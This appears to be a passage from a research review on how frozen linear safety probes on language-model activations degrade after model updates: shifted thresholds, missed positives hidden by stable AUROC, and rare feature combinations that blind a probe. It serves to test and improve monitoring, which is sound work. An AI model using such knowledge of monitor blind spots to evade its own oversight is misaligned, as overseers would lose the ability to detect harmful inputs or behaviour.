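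Tsatsos came closest, with a safety direction and 38 control directions in each model, but compared each direction only with its own earlier version. Measuring the angles between different directions would have shown whether any moved closer together as the whole set rotated. With enough labelled properties, one could repeat this measurement at several checkpoints and look for pairs that became more strongly aligned or opposed. A larger overlap alone would not establish superposition, because an invertible change can also produce one. The test would also need inputs with both properties, to check whether a refit probe can still distinguish them from inputs with neither.

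## Which checks reveal the damage

A developer who updates a model but keeps a probe frozen usually still has the probe's labelled test examples, the benign prompts used to set its threshold, and the old model. Each can be used to check the probe, but the checks can give different results. A probe can rank examples as well as before while raising many more false alarms, and a test on benign prompts doesn't show how many positives the probe misses.

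### Frozen thresholds after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim provide the most direct evidence about thresholds. They tested frozen probes for harmful prompts on 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first group has seven updates that started from a base model, six of which led to the developer's chat version. The second group has nine updates, eight of which started from models already trained to follow instructions. Shire and Kim also ran two updates from the first group on a second dataset, so each group has nine pairs of update and dataset. They tested each pair at the layer where the probe worked best before the update.

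A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 benign prompts depends on only about ten of them, so they split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, and averaged the results. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Of the 18 cells, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The table shows six of the 18.

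| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
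| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over splits, so it differs from the ratio of those two averages. The same probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change across the 18 cells. No cell met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which require AUROC to drop by at least 0.05 or end below 0.70.

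In all ten cells where the false-positive rate doubled, recall rose too, because the probe flagged more prompts of both kinds. In the last row, recall halved and AUROC again barely moved, which is more dangerous for a monitor. This is the only such case among the 18, so it is weak evidence of how often updates have this effect.

The damage may add up when a probe runs many times. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-positive rate per message can greatly understate the rate per task. In conversations of ten benign messages with independent errors, a per-message rate of 1.01% leads to at least one false alarm in about 10% of conversations, and a rate of 15.12% does so in 81% of them.

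Eight of the nine cells in the first group were damaged, compared with three of the nine in the second. But the two groups also used different prompt formats and partly different data, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. When Shire and Kim read the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, the rate doubled in none of the second group's cells and halved in two where it had not before. They also chose the layer again for this test, which may have contributed to the change. With a 5% target instead of 1%, the rate doubled in only five of the 18 cells and halved in one.

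### Why one shift has such a large effect

If an update adds the same vector $b$ to every activation, every score changes by $v \cdot b$. This leaves AUROC unchanged but can push many benign prompts above the old threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the share above the threshold from 1% to about 15%, as in the Mistral example. The same shift would raise recall from 39.6% to 85% if positives had the same spread. Actual recall was 79.1%, so a common shift explains most but not all of the change in that cell.

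Shire and Kim also accounted for changes in spread. They took the benign scores from before the update, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many reached the old threshold. Across 63 cells from the second group of updates, at several layers, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cells, compared with 73.0% using the shift alone. Many of these cells had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with the shift alone. The calculation uses the mean and spread of the new scores, so it describes the change rather than predicting it.

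The average activation can move almost at right angles to the probe and still shift scores a lot if it moves far enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. The average benign activation moved by 29 units with the general data and 51 with the safety data, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single activation entry. The cosines between these shifts and the probe were only −0.001 and 0.041. The movement along the probe, which is length times cosine, was therefore about −0.04 units with the general data and 2.1 with the safety data. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after general training and 21 times after safety training. They trained each version only once, and the damage was smaller after 100 or 400 steps than after 25.

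A common shift doesn't change the feature directions or their overlaps, so it is not evidence of superposition. A wider spread in the benign scores is more ambiguous, because either interference from new features or stretching of the activations would cause it.

### Checks on stored benign prompts

The simplest way to detect a changed false-positive rate is to score the stored benign prompts with the new model and count how many reach the threshold. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores, before (0) and after (1) the update:

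$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1 - \Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

$G$ is the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one if the scores are normally distributed. The check flags the probe if $G$, averaged over five versions of the probe, is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The comparison with other checks covered 156 layers of the models in the first group, and the threshold was damaged at about 103 of those layers.

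| Check | Damaged layers flagged | Undamaged layers cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in the last row compares two whole distributions, and it raised an alarm on almost half of the harmless changes. The estimate and the direct count performed about equally well. The count is noisy because so few benign prompts reach the threshold, while the estimate uses every score but can be wrong if the upper tail isn't normal.

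The estimate's 92% figure applies to damage as Shire and Kim defined it, a change in the false-positive rate, and not to all probe failures. That definition favours checks that use benign scores, while the AUROC rule measures something else. The 156 layers also come from only seven updates, so they are far from independent.

Even an accurate average false-positive rate can hide a problem with one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which sound alarming, 2.2 times as often. A developer who cares about a particular kind of benign prompt has to measure the false-positive rate on it separately.

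Gao calculates that at least 59 independent benign examples are needed to be 95% confident that a threshold's true false-positive rate is at most 5%. A 1% rate requires 299, the same as the number of positives needed for the opposite-pair test. With only the minimum number of examples, the threshold has to be the highest benign score, which may leave recall very low. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe for successful attacks on an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. That model had not been updated, so a probe can have a high AUROC and useless recall even before anything changes.

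### What a new threshold repairs

After rescoring the stored benign prompts, the developer can easily choose a new threshold that only 1% of them reach. In the nine cells where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-positive rate on other benign prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once, with no new labels. These prompts must come from the same kind of data as the prompts for which the developer wants a 1% false-positive rate.

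Recall does not always return to its old value after the reset. In the Mistral chat update, it went from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset, and on the second dataset it went from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cells, it was close to the old value or higher.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, uses artificial data to separate the two kinds of loss. A shift common to all scores left AUROC exactly unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. For a large shift, a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. To tell these cases apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same inputs. A pure shift changes the intercept, while a weaker signal reduces the slope.

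Benign prompts also can't be used to repair some failures. If the monitored feature's direction turns away from the probe, prompts without the feature score the same as before, so the threshold that 1% of them reach doesn't move. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts therefore changes nothing, even when a lower one would recover many positives.

Realignment has the opposite weakness. It restored AUROC in Duan's experiments, but Shire and Kim found that it often leaves the threshold wrong. They tested it on 27 updates and test settings, including nine fine-tunes of their own. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Realigned probes may therefore also need a new threshold.

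### The same checks on the toy failures

The toy model shows which failures the benign-score checks can detect. The next table uses a probe aligned with its feature, residual noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.233, which gives a 1% false-positive rate. Each new feature appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The figures are calculations, and the last column is Shire and Kim's estimated ratio $G$.

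| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC | $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 100% | 1.000 | 1 |
| All scores rise by 0.13 | 15.2% | 100% | 1.000 | 15.2 |
| Monitored direction turns by 75° | 1% | 60% | 0.966 | 1 |
| New feature with overlap 0.8 | 1.99% | 100% | 0.999 | 3.9 |
| New feature with overlap −1 (opposite pair) | 0.99% | 99% | 0.995 | 4.3 |
| Sixteen new features with overlaps near −0.06 | 0.9% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.9 |

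Neither kind of check detects the 75° rotation. Recall falls by 40 percentage points, but AUROC drops by less than 0.05 and the benign scores do not change. Scoring labelled positives would reveal the problem immediately, because their average score falls from 1 to 0.26.

For the opposite pair, $G$ gives a warning for the wrong reason. The damage consists of misses, and false alarms have become slightly rarer. $G$ responds instead to the variance of the benign scores, which nearly doubles, from 0.0100 to 0.0199, because the new feature sends 1% of them to −1. A normal distribution with this variance would have four times as many scores above the threshold, so the estimated number of false alarms quadruples. A developer who counted benign prompts above the threshold to confirm the warning would find slightly fewer than before and would probably dismiss it.

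This lucky alarm also requires a less noisy probe than most real ones. With noise of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probe still has an AUROC of 0.99 before the update, but $G$ rises only to about 1.3. Even with noise of 0.1, a new feature active on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs would not double the estimate.

In a wide layer, a single new feature barely changes the variance. With 4,096 dimensions and a typical overlap of 1/64, a feature present on 1% of inputs raises the variance by 0.02%. Such a feature is harmless alone, but some combinations are not. Among 100,000 random directions, the sixteen most negative overlaps add up to about −0.96. When all sixteen of those features are active, the probe detects its own feature only about 3% of the time, as the last row of the table shows. But ordinary inputs activate at most a few of them, so every figure in the table looks normal.

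Benign scores would reveal a more general crowding of the layer. If an update adds enough features that 50 new ones are active on a typical input, their random overlaps raise the variance from 0.010 to 0.022. The false-positive rate then rises to about 6%, and $G$ gives nearly the right answer. Score monitoring is therefore useful for detecting interference that affects many inputs, but not rare combinations.

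Comparing the old and new scores input by input is more informative. In the opposite pair, one input in a hundred drops by 1, while noise changes the others by about 0.14. A regression of the new scores on the old ones still makes the probe look healthy, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.01. A sample of about 300 unlabelled inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one such drop. Reading the affected texts might reveal what the new feature is. If they are all poems, for example, the developer can try harmful requests written as poems.

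### Reconstruction error and refit probes

A frozen dictionary's reconstruction error would reveal the opposite pair more directly, but it would not reveal a new feature halfway between two old directions. In a wide layer, the error adds up over thousands of dimensions, while a probe depends on only one of them. A higher error shows that the activations have changed, but not which probe is at risk.

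Comparing a frozen probe with a refit one reveals the 75° turn above but not the opposite pair. It can also miss threshold damage if it uses only AUROC. Shire and Kim found that probes refit after an update ranked prompts about as well as the original probes had before it, with a median change of +0.002. The updates therefore destroyed little of the information that linear probes use on ordinary prompts, even where the frozen threshold was badly wrong.

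Comparing the directions themselves, as some researchers do, is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle by which a safety direction turned and the change in a frozen probe's AUROC.

Varshney adds that two estimates of an unchanged direction differ because each uses a limited sample. Take $n$ examples of each class, split them in half, and estimate the direction on each half as the difference between the class averages. The expected cosine between the two estimates is about

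$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations of one activation entry. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 examples per class, this cosine was between 0.978 and 0.994. When Varshney stored the weights with 4 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, compared with 0.980 between halves of the data within the 4-bit model. The direction had therefore probably moved, by about 15°. For a probe along the original direction, a turn of 15° reduces the signal by only 3.5%.

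### Tests that combine features on purpose

Testing whether a probe misses rare combinations requires inputs that contain the monitored feature together with others. A developer could write these inputs by listing 1,000 properties, such as verse, legal language or Portuguese, and writing three harmful requests with each, for a total of 3,000 labelled prompts. If the probe normally detects 90% of harmful requests, it will miss all three requests for a given property by chance only once in a thousand times, so the test should wrongly flag about one property.

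The number of prompts needed grows quickly with the size of the combinations. The same 1,000 properties form 499,500 pairs, which would need about 1.5 million prompts, and testing every set of sixteen is impossible. Misses are also weaker evidence of damage when recall is low. With a recall of 40%, as in several of Shire and Kim's cells before the update, three misses in a row happen by chance 22% of the time. Comparing the scores of the same request with and without the added property is a better check in such cases.

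The other option is to add known directions together. A linear probe's score is a sum, so adding feature $j$ with value $f_j$ changes it by $(v \cdot w_j) f_j$, which can be computed without running a model on the combined text. Checking 100,000 estimated directions takes one dot product each. If the features are sorted by how much they lower the score, the first $k$ are the most harmful combination of $k$ features. The developer can then see how many features it would take to push a typical positive below the threshold.

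Estimating the overlaps in the new model takes the most work. Benign texts can help because, in the additive model, a property that lowers the scores of harmful requests should lower benign scores by the same amount. In the toy example, with noise of 0.1 before and after the update, the average change over about 50 benign texts with a property is enough to detect a new overlap of −0.06. Detecting an overlap of 1/64 would take about 740 texts. These texts need labels for the property but not for harmfulness. The estimate works only if one subtracts the update's effect on other texts, because a shift common to all texts would otherwise look like an overlap.

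Some evidence suggests that overlap between concept directions can identify difficult combinations of concepts in real models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated each concept's direction from texts containing it, then ranked combinations by how much their directions overlapped. In small networks that carried out artificial commands such as "jump twice", accuracy was lowest on the combinations with the most overlap. The ranking also predicted language models' errors on questions that join two facts and on factual recall in different languages.

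However, Lu and colleagues measured the models' own errors, not those of a frozen probe. Their ranking ignores the sign of each overlap, and a probe test would need that sign to tell misses from false alarms. They also had to subtract the average activation of each broad type of text, because differences between types otherwise dominated the angles.

Sums of directions can give wrong answers. The list of features may omit the one that matters, or no real text may contain the combination. The network may also compute different feature values when properties occur together, and many models rescale the activation before a probe reads it. The sums are therefore best used to choose a few combinations to write as real prompts and run through both the old and the new model.

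If the old probe catches those prompts on the old model but misses them on the new one, refitting can help identify the cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate a suitable split for three features. Features 1 and 2 appear together in the training data, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. A developer could fit one probe without the combined prompts and another with some of them, then test both on the rest. If only the second probe works, the information is still there in linear form, and the first probe lacked the examples needed to find it. If both fail, the features may now share a dimension, or the network may no longer compute the monitored feature on those inputs.
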